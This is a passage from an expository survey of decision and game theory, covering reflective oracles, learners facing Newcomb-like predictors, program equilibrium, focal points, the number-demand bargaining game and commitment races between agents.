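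Classical game theory gets the same result by listing the players separately and allowing them to use mixed strategies. Here each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of her environment, and equilibrium follows from CDT and the oracle's rules. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

Conversely, any method of finding equilibria can find the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions about programs that consult the oracle only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues show this by constructing a game whose equilibria give suitable answers. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering yes. This player's payoff for choosing 0 is the question's threshold, and the expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that the question's program outputs 1. Since a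 program may consult the oracle several times, the game also has copies of each main player to supply independent answers. The copies play a form of matching pennies against further players, which forces them to use the same probabilities as the originals.

A bounded agent can't use a full reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can make estimates that eventually approach the right answers, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. The paper also says that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle. This gap is serious because different oracles can lead to different equilibria of the same game, so agents who consulted different ones would have no guarantee of playing any equilibrium together.

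### Sources of chance for a bounded agent

The gains from choosing at random depend on the predictor knowing the chooser's probabilities without knowing how her coin will land. A bounded agent therefore needs a source of randomness whose output the predictor can't compute. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, to predict a program that randomises, an adversary would need not only its source code but also the exact state of the machine, which determines its pseudo-random numbers, and the exact content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream or a hardware random number generator. They think artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently in practice, but that doing so takes people some effort.

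Aaronson couldn't choose randomly enough to beat his own program for predicting key presses, although he knew exactly how it worked. The program was right about one student exactly half the time, and he said he "just used his free will". Neal suggests another method that needs no equipment, which is to take one box if the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number. The chooser probably doesn't know the sum in advance, but a predictor that simulates her thoughts in enough detail could also work it out, so the choice is random only from her point of view.

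Pseudo-random numbers raise the same difficulty for programs. A generator calculates them from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who has the seed and the code can reproduce the whole sequence. Whether such numbers are good enough depends on how much the predictor can compute. Oesterheld and colleagues call a sequence random relative to a time limit if no method that runs within the limit can select entries in advance whose average differs from the expected one. Distant binary digits of π probably behave this way for any realistic agent. If one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and another pays 0.6 for certain, a bounded agent should take the 0.6, even though the digit has a definite value. A predictor that can compute far enough could predict the same digits exactly, just as Hibbard's stronger player eventually defeats a pseudo-random opponent.

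If the predictor copies the seed along with the program, randomising can reduce what the agent earns. In the simplified adversarial offer, the separate run would always make the same choice as the agent, so the second option would pay 0 whenever she took it. Taking it a quarter of the time would earn 0.375 instead of 0.5625, and the ratifiable mixture would earn only 0.25, so she should always take the first option.

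If the predictor copied her seed, all three simulations would do whatever the real chooser was about to do, so the box would be full exactly when she took one box. Her average payoff in dollars would again be 1,000 + 999,000*p*, as in Aaronson's version, although the forecast would now always be right. At *p* ≈ 0.99983, she would average about $167 less than by always taking one box, whereas with independent simulations she would average eight cents more. If she isn't sure whether the predictor has her seed, any amount of randomising lowers her average unless she puts the probability that it does below 0.001.

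In Cooper and colleagues' games, shared random numbers let the programs detect and punish a player that defected at random. But in the simplified adversarial offer, sharing the numbers removes the benefit of choosing at random, because the agent needs the two runs to differ sometimes.

Some theories of learning effectively require an agent to randomise in problems like this one, because she must minimise regret, the difference between what she received and what the best option would have paid. In the simplified adversarial offer, a deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 whichever option she takes, and randomising independently can reduce it. Oesterheld and colleagues object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on access to independent randomness, which some agents might lack.

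They also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret lowers the agent's payoff. Let *p* be the probability that she takes the first option. That option pays ¼ + *p*/2, and the second always pays *p*/4 more. Her average payoff rises with *p*, from 0.25 if she never takes the first option to 0.75 if she always does. Her regret, *p*²/4, also rises with *p*, so to minimise it she has to take the second option every time, and she gets the lowest average payoff. A causal theorist could accept this result, because regret compares the two options with *p* held fixed, just as the dominance argument compares two acts with the contents of the box held fixed.

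## Agents that learn how their choices are predicted

A chooser who can't work out the forecast can still face the predictor many times and record how much each choice paid. Her conclusion depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts each individual choice and is right 90% of the time, she averages $900,000 when she takes one box and $101,000 when she takes both, so she learns to take one.

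Suppose the predictor knows only her current probability *p* of taking one box, and has probability *p* of filling the box, as in Aaronson's version. When *p* is 0.9, one-boxing rounds average $900,000 and two-boxing rounds $901,000. Two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage at every other *p*, so she drifts towards always taking both boxes, like the simple learner that repeatedly met Drescher's predictor. She compares the two acts accurately at each *p*, but never compares the results of different values of *p*.

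### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a general model of such cases. Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the act. In the paper's model, the Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is the probability that she would take each act in each state.

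The main example is a self-driving car whose maker tests careful and aggressive driving by picking one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving does better because it prevents enough accidents to make up for slower trips. The maker then puts many careful cars on the road. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, so trips take much longer than they would if nobody knew the policy, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test was a poor guide to how an always-careful car would perform because the car it measured was careful only half the time.

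Bell and colleagues study value-based learners. Such a learner estimates the expected reward of each act in each state, corrects the estimate after every round, and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if she settles on a policy and her estimates become accurate for it, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act she still takes is at least as good as any other, given the policy. Otherwise a better act would eventually have the highest estimate, and she would switch to it. Several standard learning rules make the estimates accurate if she keeps trying every act and the rewards change smoothly with the policy.

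In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and two-boxing has an expected payoff 5 higher. The average payoff of the whole policy is

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. Always taking both boxes earns 5, the lowest average of any policy, but it is the only ratifiable policy. So if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, it must settle on always taking both.

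She could avoid this by no longer experimenting. The theorem would then require only that the acts she keeps taking be equally good, which is automatically true if she always takes the same act. But she would have to stop when one-boxing happened to have the higher estimate, and in other problems stopping early would leave her stuck with a bad act.

A more reliable remedy is to assign values to whole policies. A learner that always takes one box for a long period, and always takes both for another long period, finds average payoffs of 10 and 5 respectively. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind come to use the best policy they consider. This approach is difficult because there are so many policies. Even with two acts and 20 states, there are more than a million deterministic policies, so a practical learner would have to estimate the value of policies it has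 never tried.

### Learners that never settle

When rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, some ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. The agent survives only if it is in the other city. The one ratifiable policy is to pick each city with probability 1/2. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from rare experiments, never mixes evenly, so its policy never settles.

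Softmax learners choose each act with a probability that depends on its estimated value, so two acts with nearly equal estimates get nearly equal probabilities. This lets the learners mix, but they don't always settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, and learning pushes a softmax learner away from that policy whenever it gets close.

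Even if a learner keeps switching, she can't divide her time between one-boxing and two-boxing in the long run. If she nearly always takes the act with the higher estimate, two acts can each keep a lasting share of her choices only if they earn the same when she sticks to them. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, so the share of one of these acts must fall to zero. In Death in Damascus, staying with either city earns nothing, and she can go on alternating.

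The experiments in the 2021 paper used very small problems. In one variant of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 5 even if Death finds her in Aleppo. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and this policy is also ratifiable. Softmax learners reliably found it within 5,000 rounds if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. They did worse at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied their probabilities, when a win paid 1 and a loss cost 10. In all five softmax runs shown, the policy kept changing. Learners that chose the move with the highest estimated value cycled through the moves more and more slowly. Bell and colleagues suspected that neither kind of learner ever settles on a policy in this game, but couldn't prove it. The simulations are weak evidence about large neural networks, though the theorem about ratifiable policies covers such networks if their estimates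 become accurate.

### Testing every hypothesis that promises more

Oesterheld and colleagues approach learning differently. Their agent doesn't keep a value for each act. In every round she chooses an option and estimates the reward she will get, while a collection of hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward. A hypothesis can be any program that runs within a given time limit. The agent counts as rational if she meets two requirements:

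- In the long run, her estimates are on average no higher than her rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate in infinitely many rounds, she must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. She may go on rejecting it only if its total shortfall in these tests, promises minus rewards, grows without limit.

An auction among the hypotheses satisfies both requirements. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so one that promises too much soon runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test. Running the auction takes slightly more computing time than the hypotheses are allowed.

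Suppose this agent repeatedly meets a predictor that foresees every choice, including her tests. The hypothesis "take one box and expect $1,000,000" is always accurate, so she can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, she must always expect at least $1,000,000, and the ban on overestimating means that she must also earn at least that much on average. She also tests a hypothesis that predicts $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, but each test pays only $1,000. The share of rounds in which she takes both boxes therefore tends to zero.

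The theory defines no reward for options the agent didn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues left them out deliberately, because such rewards lead to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. The theory therefore can't express the causal theorist's claim that each time the agent took one box, taking both would have paid $1,000 more, but it doesn't refute that claim either.

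One-boxing also depends on the forecast being too hard for the hypotheses to compute. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a hypothesis can always identify an option and a reward which that option guarantees, the agent's average reward must eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. Suppose some hypothesis can compute the forecast. It then knows that taking both boxes guarantees the contents plus $1,000. Let *F* be the long-run share of rounds in which the box is full, and *f* the share in which she takes one box. The theorem requires

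*F* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *f*) × $1,000 ≥ *F* × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which is possible only if *f* is zero. She ends up taking both boxes, like Drescher's chooser. The two results don't conflict, because no hypothesis can compute a forecast that is always right about this agent. If one could, *f* would have to be both 1 and 0.

### What happens when two such agents meet

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that when two of these agents play the same game against each other repeatedly, each averages at least a certain minimum in the long run. This minimum is the most she can guarantee herself with a single act, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, it is 1, which she guarantees by defecting. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their minimum, some pair of these agents will end up playing arbitrarily close to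 it.

Each agent scores 3 when both cooperate, so two such agents can learn to cooperate. Two older kinds of learner always end up defecting in this game. One responds to how often its opponent has cooperated, and the other minimises regret.

Cooperation can survive the testing requirement, but only if the other agent often defects during the tests. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises slightly more than 3, its promise exceeds the agent's own estimate, so she has to keep testing it, and defecting against a cooperator yields 5. She can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the tests yield about 3 or less on average. If the other agent cooperates in a fraction *q* of the tests, the average is 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so *q* can't be much more than 1/2. The other agent must therefore defect in about half of the tests or more, even though both cooperate in nearly all other rounds. Some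 pairs of agents meet this condition and others don't, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Agents that plan for the worst case

A learner who has met a predictor only a few times may have no good basis for assigning a probability to its being accurate. Without settling on one, an infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of probability distributions, work out the expected payoff of a policy under each, and judge the policy by the lowest. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and somebody may change both probabilities within those ranges before every play. She plays the second machine because its lowest possible payout probability is higher. She stays with it even after a run of wins on the first, because the odds may change as soon as she switches.

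Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and gave it a Newcomb problem with prizes of 10 and 1. The predictor reads the agent's probability *p* of taking one box. If its accuracy is *a*, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

*q* = (2*a* − 1)*p* + (1 − *a*),

so a perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*, and a useless one always with probability 1/2. A policy earns 10*q* + (1 − *p*) on average. This rises with *p* when 10(2*a* − 1) is more than 1, that is, when *a* is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy, and switched from two boxes to one at 0.55.

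The experiment shows less than the paper's abstract suggests. Aryal and colleagues told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and there was no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to address. Any program that compares whole policies by their expected payoff would have done the same. They claim in the abstract that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents", but they support this by argument and did not simulate those agents. They point out that an agent following CDT would take both boxes, and grant that one following EDT would take one.

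The worst-case rule would matter if the agent didn't know the accuracy. Suppose she knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always taking one box then guarantees 5, and always taking both guarantees 2. Tossing a fair coin earns 5.5 at any accuracy, because *q* is then always 1/2. No other policy guarantees as much, so an infra-Bayesian agent would randomise. She would switch to always taking one box only if she could rule out accuracies below 0.55.

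Aryal and colleagues tested learning in a separate problem without a predictor. One of two slot machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In risky worlds, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while ordinary Bayesian agents did. Its caution helped when compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong, but otherwise led to larger losses. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent started out 99% sure that its world was safe, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

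### Learners that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn to predict themselves and one another at the same time. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian learner, who has beliefs about an environment that responds to her acts, each agent has beliefs about whole "universes" that include her own policy as well as everyone else's. Her own act is therefore evidence about which universe she is in, and so about what similar agents are doing. If she ranks acts by expected payoff given these beliefs, she reasons much as EDT recommends.

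Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games their agents come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", provided that each agent gives some probability to the true universe and never completely rules out any of her own acts. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one by her own beliefs, including what she thinks her acts reveal about the others. Her beliefs must also correctly predict the actual course of play, but they need not be right about what would have happened if she had acted differently.

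When two agents reason about each other, it is hard to ensure that each gives some probability to the truth. The first agent's policy depends on her beliefs about the second. If we add that policy to the possibilities the second agent considers, the second agent's policy changes, and it may no longer be among the possibilities the first agent considers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that avoids this circularity and considers every computable universe, but it is a theoretical ideal that no bounded agent could run in full.

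Their prisoner's dilemma example needs a much simpler prior. Two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives this a prior probability *c*, and otherwise supposes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far, when the other player did too. After a run of mutual defection, her probability that she is playing a copy is

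*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*).

The probability that the players are copies rises as *m* falls, because a run of mutual defection requires one policy that defects every time if they are copies, but two if they are independent. With the payoffs in the example, both agents defect until this probability passes 1/2 and cooperate from then on. If *c* is 0.1, *m* has to fall below 1/9. If policies that defect forever make up a fifth of the pool's prior probability, *m* never gets that low, and the agents never cooperate. With the payoffs of Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, a probability just above 0.001 that the players are copies would be enough for them to cooperate.

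Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian learner can reach the same cooperation through a false belief. She considers that the environment may copy her move, rather than that the other player may be a copy of her. She then cooperates because she thinks this makes the other player cooperate. The two moves always match, so nothing in the game contradicts her. A learner may therefore be unable to tell from experience alone whether her choice causes the matching choice or is only a sign of it.

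The equilibrium notion becomes very weak once agents are also uncertain about their rewards, because any combination of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent who is convinced that one-boxing would bring disaster never tries it and so never learns that she is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues see this as a reason for agents to explore more actively. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues do so by design, since they would test a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward for one-boxing.

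### Whether later rounds are the motive

A causal theorist can object that repeated play changes the problem. Kosoy and Demski's impatient chooser took one box only if she valued later rounds enough. A learner may likewise take one box to gain in later rounds, and we could then infer nothing from its choice about somebody who faces the boxes once.

This is a good objection to any experiment in which the learner values later rewards and the predictor relies on her record, but it doesn't explain the results above. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma example give later rounds no weight, and the requirements of Oesterheld and colleagues concern only the reward in the current round. Their theorem also shows what such an agent would do if one-boxing were purely an investment, as it is when the predictor forecasts that she will repeat her last choice. A hypothesis that can see her last choice can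 compute this forecast, so by the earlier calculation she ends up taking both boxes and getting $1,000 a round. She takes one box only when the forecast tracks the choice she is making now. Repetition can also favour two-boxing, as it does for a value-based learner when the predictor knows only her probabilities.

Repetition gives the learner a record of what happened when she took each act, which a person facing the boxes once lacks. Oesterheld and colleagues' guarantees for their agents hold only in the limit, so they allow any behaviour in the first round, or the first thousand. A causal theorist can accept that the record is accurate. Nozick's chooser already knows that one-boxers nearly always find the million, and a causal theorist who had seen this in a thousand rounds of her own would still take both boxes in the last one.

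## Many self-consistent outcomes: focal points and commitment

Two programs that read each other may have many self-consistent outcomes, in which each program's choice and its prediction of the other are both correct. Newcomb's problem has only two, one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. The predictor is indifferent between them, so a chooser who thinks her decision determines which one occurs can pick the one that pays her more. When both programs have payoffs, their programmers may prefer different outcomes. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't settle which outcome the programmers should aim for, because any of these outcomes would be stable if both programmers expected it.

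### How many outcomes programs can sustain

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium. They depend on each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she responds as well as she can to their strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, each player's threat point is 1, which she can guarantee by defecting.

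According to the theorem, any combination of strategies that gives every player at least her threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. The proof extends the copy-matching program. For two players it goes as follows:

1. Choose a target, which is a strategy for each player, possibly a randomised one, such that both get at least their threat points.
2. Write one program that contains the target and, for each player, the strategy that holds her to her threat point. Both players submit this program.
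3. The program compares the other program's text with its own. If the texts match, it plays its part in the target.
4. If they differ, it plays the strategy that punishes the other player.

A player who submits any other program gets at most her threat point, so she can't gain by switching. No program equilibrium gives either player less than her threat point, because in a two-player game she can guarantee herself that amount by submitting a program that ignores the other's code and plays her safest mixed strategy.

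Some of these equilibria are lopsided. Suppose the target is that the first program always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 0.4. The first player then averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the second averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. The first player would prefer that they each get 3, but if she alone submits a different program, the second program defects and she gets at most 1.

The theorem resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) summarises it, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any average of the game's outcomes that gives each player at least her threat point. They punish deviations in later rounds, whereas programs can respond to a deviation in the other program's text. Repeated play also lets players average two outcomes by alternating between them. Tennenholtz's programs can't always reproduce such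 an average, because they randomise independently. Critch and colleagues note that in another early model, by Kalai and colleagues, the people choosing the programs randomise, but the programs themselves are deterministic.

Copy-matching programs are fragile, but sturdier programs can sustain just as many efficient outcomes in two-player games. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only simulate each other can sustain every outcome that gives both players more than their threat points and satisfies a slightly strengthened form of Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if any change that helps one player hurts the other, so these are the outcomes players are most likely to argue about.

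### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people choose among equilibria. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Any place would work if both chose it, and the most common choice was the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. It stands out to everyone, and each person chooses it because she expects the others to notice it too.

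Which option stands out depends on what the players have in common. Grand Central was an obvious choice for people who travelled to New York by train, but a program that knew only the city's street grid might pick the middle of the map. Programmers need some shared background too. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that they can agree on a program if they talk first, but that this is hard when they work independently and at different times. Without an agreement, two copy-matching programs would probably differ in their wording and defect against each other.

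Filan entered a tournament for short programs that read each other's code. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated if they found a line of text meaning "I will cooperate with you" in the other program. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program in an earlier tournament contained the right words but defected anyway. A signal like this can coordinate programs whose authors want the same outcome, but it doesn't protect against an author whose program includes the signal and defects.

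### Whether limited computation makes some outcomes focal

Limited computation might create focal points. Suppose two programs must divide $10 million to the nearest cent. There are about a billion possible divisions, far more than a small program can check. If each program checks simple divisions first, both will soon find the equal one. If each has also determined that the other searches this way, both may settle on the equal division.

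There are 1,023 binary strings of fewer than ten digits, so a program that considers only divisions with descriptions this short can examine at most 1,023 of them. That is still a long list, and it includes unfair divisions, because "everything to the first player" is as easy to describe as "half each". The argument must therefore also assume that both programs rank the same simple outcome first, and nobody has proved this for bounded programs in general.

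Exact copies don't need this assumption. They always make the same choice, so in a symmetric game they can only reach symmetric outcomes. But this doesn't show what happens when different authors write different programs for a game with many efficient outcomes.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, proved that limited memory can select an outcome in repeated two-player games where one outcome is better for both players than every other. Each player gives a small probability to the other being a simple type that remembers only a limited number of past rounds and doesn't try to maximise its payoff. The repeated game then has equilibria without randomisation, and all of them give payoffs close to the best ones. Without the doubt about the other player, there can also be poor equilibria. The players already agree about which outcome is best, so the result doesn't settle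 how two programs should divide a sum of money.

In other results, many outcomes remain possible even when computation is limited. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) includes a folk theorem for repeated games in which a program must be able to carry out every strategy. The players can still reach every feasible combination of payoffs at or above their threat points, provided the payoffs are rational numbers. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* gives a broad folk theorem for games in which payoffs shrink as programs take longer to run. Game theorists have also studied players who prefer simpler strategies when the payoffs are equal. Whether this preference narrows the set of equilibria depends on details such as whether the players may randomise.

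The proofs of these folk theorems only have to show that suitable strategies exist. They don't describe how two authors with small budgets would search for programs, so the conjecture about focal points could still be true of real programs. For now, it rests mainly on an analogy with how people behave.

### The number-demand game

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a bargaining game that it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. Two players each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets her own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

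One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very good predictor, and reasons like this:

1. Whatever number I write, the agent will know it before it writes its own.
2. If I write 9, the agent gets $1 by writing 1, nothing by writing 0, and nothing by writing anything higher.
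3. It will therefore write 1, and I can safely write 9.

The human writes 9, the agent foresees this and writes 1, and the human gets nine times as much as the agent, despite being the weaker predictor. Writing 10 would be riskier for the human, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent loses because it works out the other side's decision and then treats it as fixed. The human needs to know only that the agent will choose its best response to whatever number it predicts. If the agent would instead write 5 in response to a 9, and the human knew this, the human would write 5 as well.

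Now suppose that neither player can foresee the other's number. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, since a player who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less. There are also equilibria in which the players randomise. Suppose each writes 9 with probability 8/9 and 1 with probability 1/9. Against such an opponent,

- writing 1 always earns $1,
- writing 9 earns $9 with probability 1/9, which is $1 on average,
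- writing a number *n* from 2 to 8 earns *n*/9 dollars on average, which is less than $1,
- writing 0 or 10 earns nothing.

Neither player can do better than $1, so the mixture is an equilibrium. The players both write 9, and get nothing, in 64 cases out of 81. If both write 5, they get $5 each.

The same calculation works for less extreme pairs of demands:

| Numbers each player mixes between | Probability of the higher number | Chance that both get nothing | Average payoff to each |
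|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 8/9 | 79% | $1 |
| 8 and 2 | 3/4 | 56% | $2 |
| 7 and 3 | 4/7 | 33% | $3 |
| 6 and 4 | 1/3 | 11% | $4 |
| Always 5 | – | 0% | $5 |

Each player would be better off if both wrote 5, and 5–5 is a natural focal point because it is the only equal split that uses all the money. Two exact copies that knew they were copies would have a further reason to choose it, because they share at most $10 and so can't get more than $5 each on average. But for players who aren't copies, the payoffs alone don't rule out 9–1, because a player who expects her opponent to write 9 still does best by writing 1.

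### When the weaker player has the advantage

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet prove that a similar advantage exists in repeated games. The weaker player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that picks each move according to its current state. The stronger player has no such limit, and she has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton. In some games, the weaker player can exploit that strategy to "blackmail" her.

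The following automaton shows how the blackmail works in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. It needs five states:

- As long as the other player cooperates, it alternates between cooperating and defecting.
- If she ever defects, it defects until she has cooperated three times in a row, and then starts again.

If she always cooperates, she averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and the automaton averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4. If she always defects, she gets only 1. If she defects each time the automaton cooperates and then makes amends for three rounds, she averages 5/4 = 1.25. Her best reply is to always cooperate. Whoever submits the automaton can count on her to discover this, because her dominant strategy always finds the best reply in the long run.

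Gilboa and Samet allow only automata that can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that without this condition an automaton could punish an early move forever. The stronger player can't know in advance which move to avoid, so no strategy would be best against every automaton. Fortnow and Whang address this by judging her only on what she does after a grace period, during which she can learn about her opponent.

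Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until the other player happens to make one particular sequence of moves. With 21 states, the sequence can be 20 moves long, which gives more than a million possibilities. They also show that the result doesn't extend to weaker players who may use any reasonably fast program. One such program for the prisoner's dilemma has a best reply, but no program can play even a nearly best one.

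The weaker player's advantage disappears in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player can then hold any automaton's long-run payoff down to the most it could have guaranteed itself. The automaton can't blackmail her, because no outcome is better for both of them than fighting. The player with more computing power also won in Hibbard's zero-sum prediction game, but the advantage may have to be very large to make a difference. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) considers games in which both players use automata and one automaton has, for example, the square or cube of the other's number of states. In zero-sum games, even this advantage stops helping as both automata grow.

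### The race to commit first

In the number-demand game, a player does well if her number is already fixed when the other player works it out. Each player therefore has a reason to decide early and to avoid learning anything about the other that would tempt her to back down. If both write 9 without considering what the other will do, they both get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in a 2019 forum post and warned that agents may rush into commitments before they have thought enough to make good ones.

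Demanding a lot can be sensible given what a player knows, even if she later regrets it. Suppose half of the people she might meet will foresee her number and accommodate it, 30% will write 5 whatever she does, and 20% will write 9 whatever she does. Writing 9 earns 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 on average. Writing 5 earns 0.8 × $5 = $4, because it fails only against those who write 9. She should therefore write 9, but if everybody has the same beliefs and reasons this way, everybody writes 9 and nobody gets paid.

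*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay about conflict between advanced AI systems, argues that agents who are uncertain about each other won't necessarily avoid conflict, even though there is always another outcome both would have preferred. The essay distinguishes bargaining from problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players agree on a better outcome and only need a way to reach it. Programs that cooperate if the other does can solve those problems. In bargaining, each side wants a different efficient outcome, and greater ability doesn't obviously bring them closer together.

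An agent that chooses policies has some protection against blackmail. In a story by Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost him and an AI trading system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. A system that follows CDT would pay once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. A system that chooses policies would refuse to pay, so he does not release the virus.

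The refusal works only because the blackmailer bases his decision on what the system will do. If he has also adopted a policy regardless of the other side's response, he releases the virus, the system refuses, and both lose $150 million. The essay raises this objection to the idea that updateless agents can avoid commitment races. Such agents needn't commit rashly, since they can later follow the policy that a wiser version of themselves would have chosen at the start. But if both ignore any information about the other's demand that would weaken their own position, they are again choosing their demands blindly. Each then has a reason to demand more if she thinks the other is likely to give way.

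### Whether similar reasoners would agree on a fair split

One proposed solution is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair demands often enough that they earn less than a fair one. In the number-demand game, an agent that foresees a 9 could write 1 with a probability slightly below 5/9 and write 5 otherwise. The other player would then average just under $5 by writing 9, but could get $5 for certain by writing 5. Against a 6, the agent would write 4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The agent loses some money against players who demand too much, but nobody who understands its policy has a reason to demand too much.

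There are good reasons to expect many agents to make fair demands. The essay is sceptical of the solution as a whole, but accepts that a wider range of agents will agree to a fair demand than to an unfair one, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric kinds of fairness. If two agents also reason in nearly the same way, a policy-choosing theorist can add that their decisions to be fair are correlated.

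That last step requires much more similarity than a shared decision theory. Two agents could both follow updateless decision theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts when they run out of time. Selection for successful bargainers would not necessarily make them alike either. The success of a bargaining method depends on whom an agent bargains with, so agents with different histories may end up with different methods. Some may also have to commit long before they are good at this kind of reasoning.

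Even agents who sincerely want a fair split can disagree about what it is. Suppose two programs must divide 100 hours on a shared computer, the second can use at most 40 hours, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Two well-known rules of bargaining theory give different answers:

| Rule | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule, which makes the product of the two gains as large as possible | 60 hours | 40 hours |
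| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives both the same fraction of the most they could have had | 71.4 hours | 28.6 hours |

Both rules are simple and treat the programs symmetrically. But if the first program follows the other rule while the second follows Nash's, their demands total 111.4 hours and they get nothing.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way to reduce the losses from such disagreements. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists fallbacks that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, after an outcome worth 100 to each, it might offer one worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then one worth 96 and 98. The two sides go down their lists until they reach an outcome on both. They avoid the worst result, but they lose something on the way, so neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

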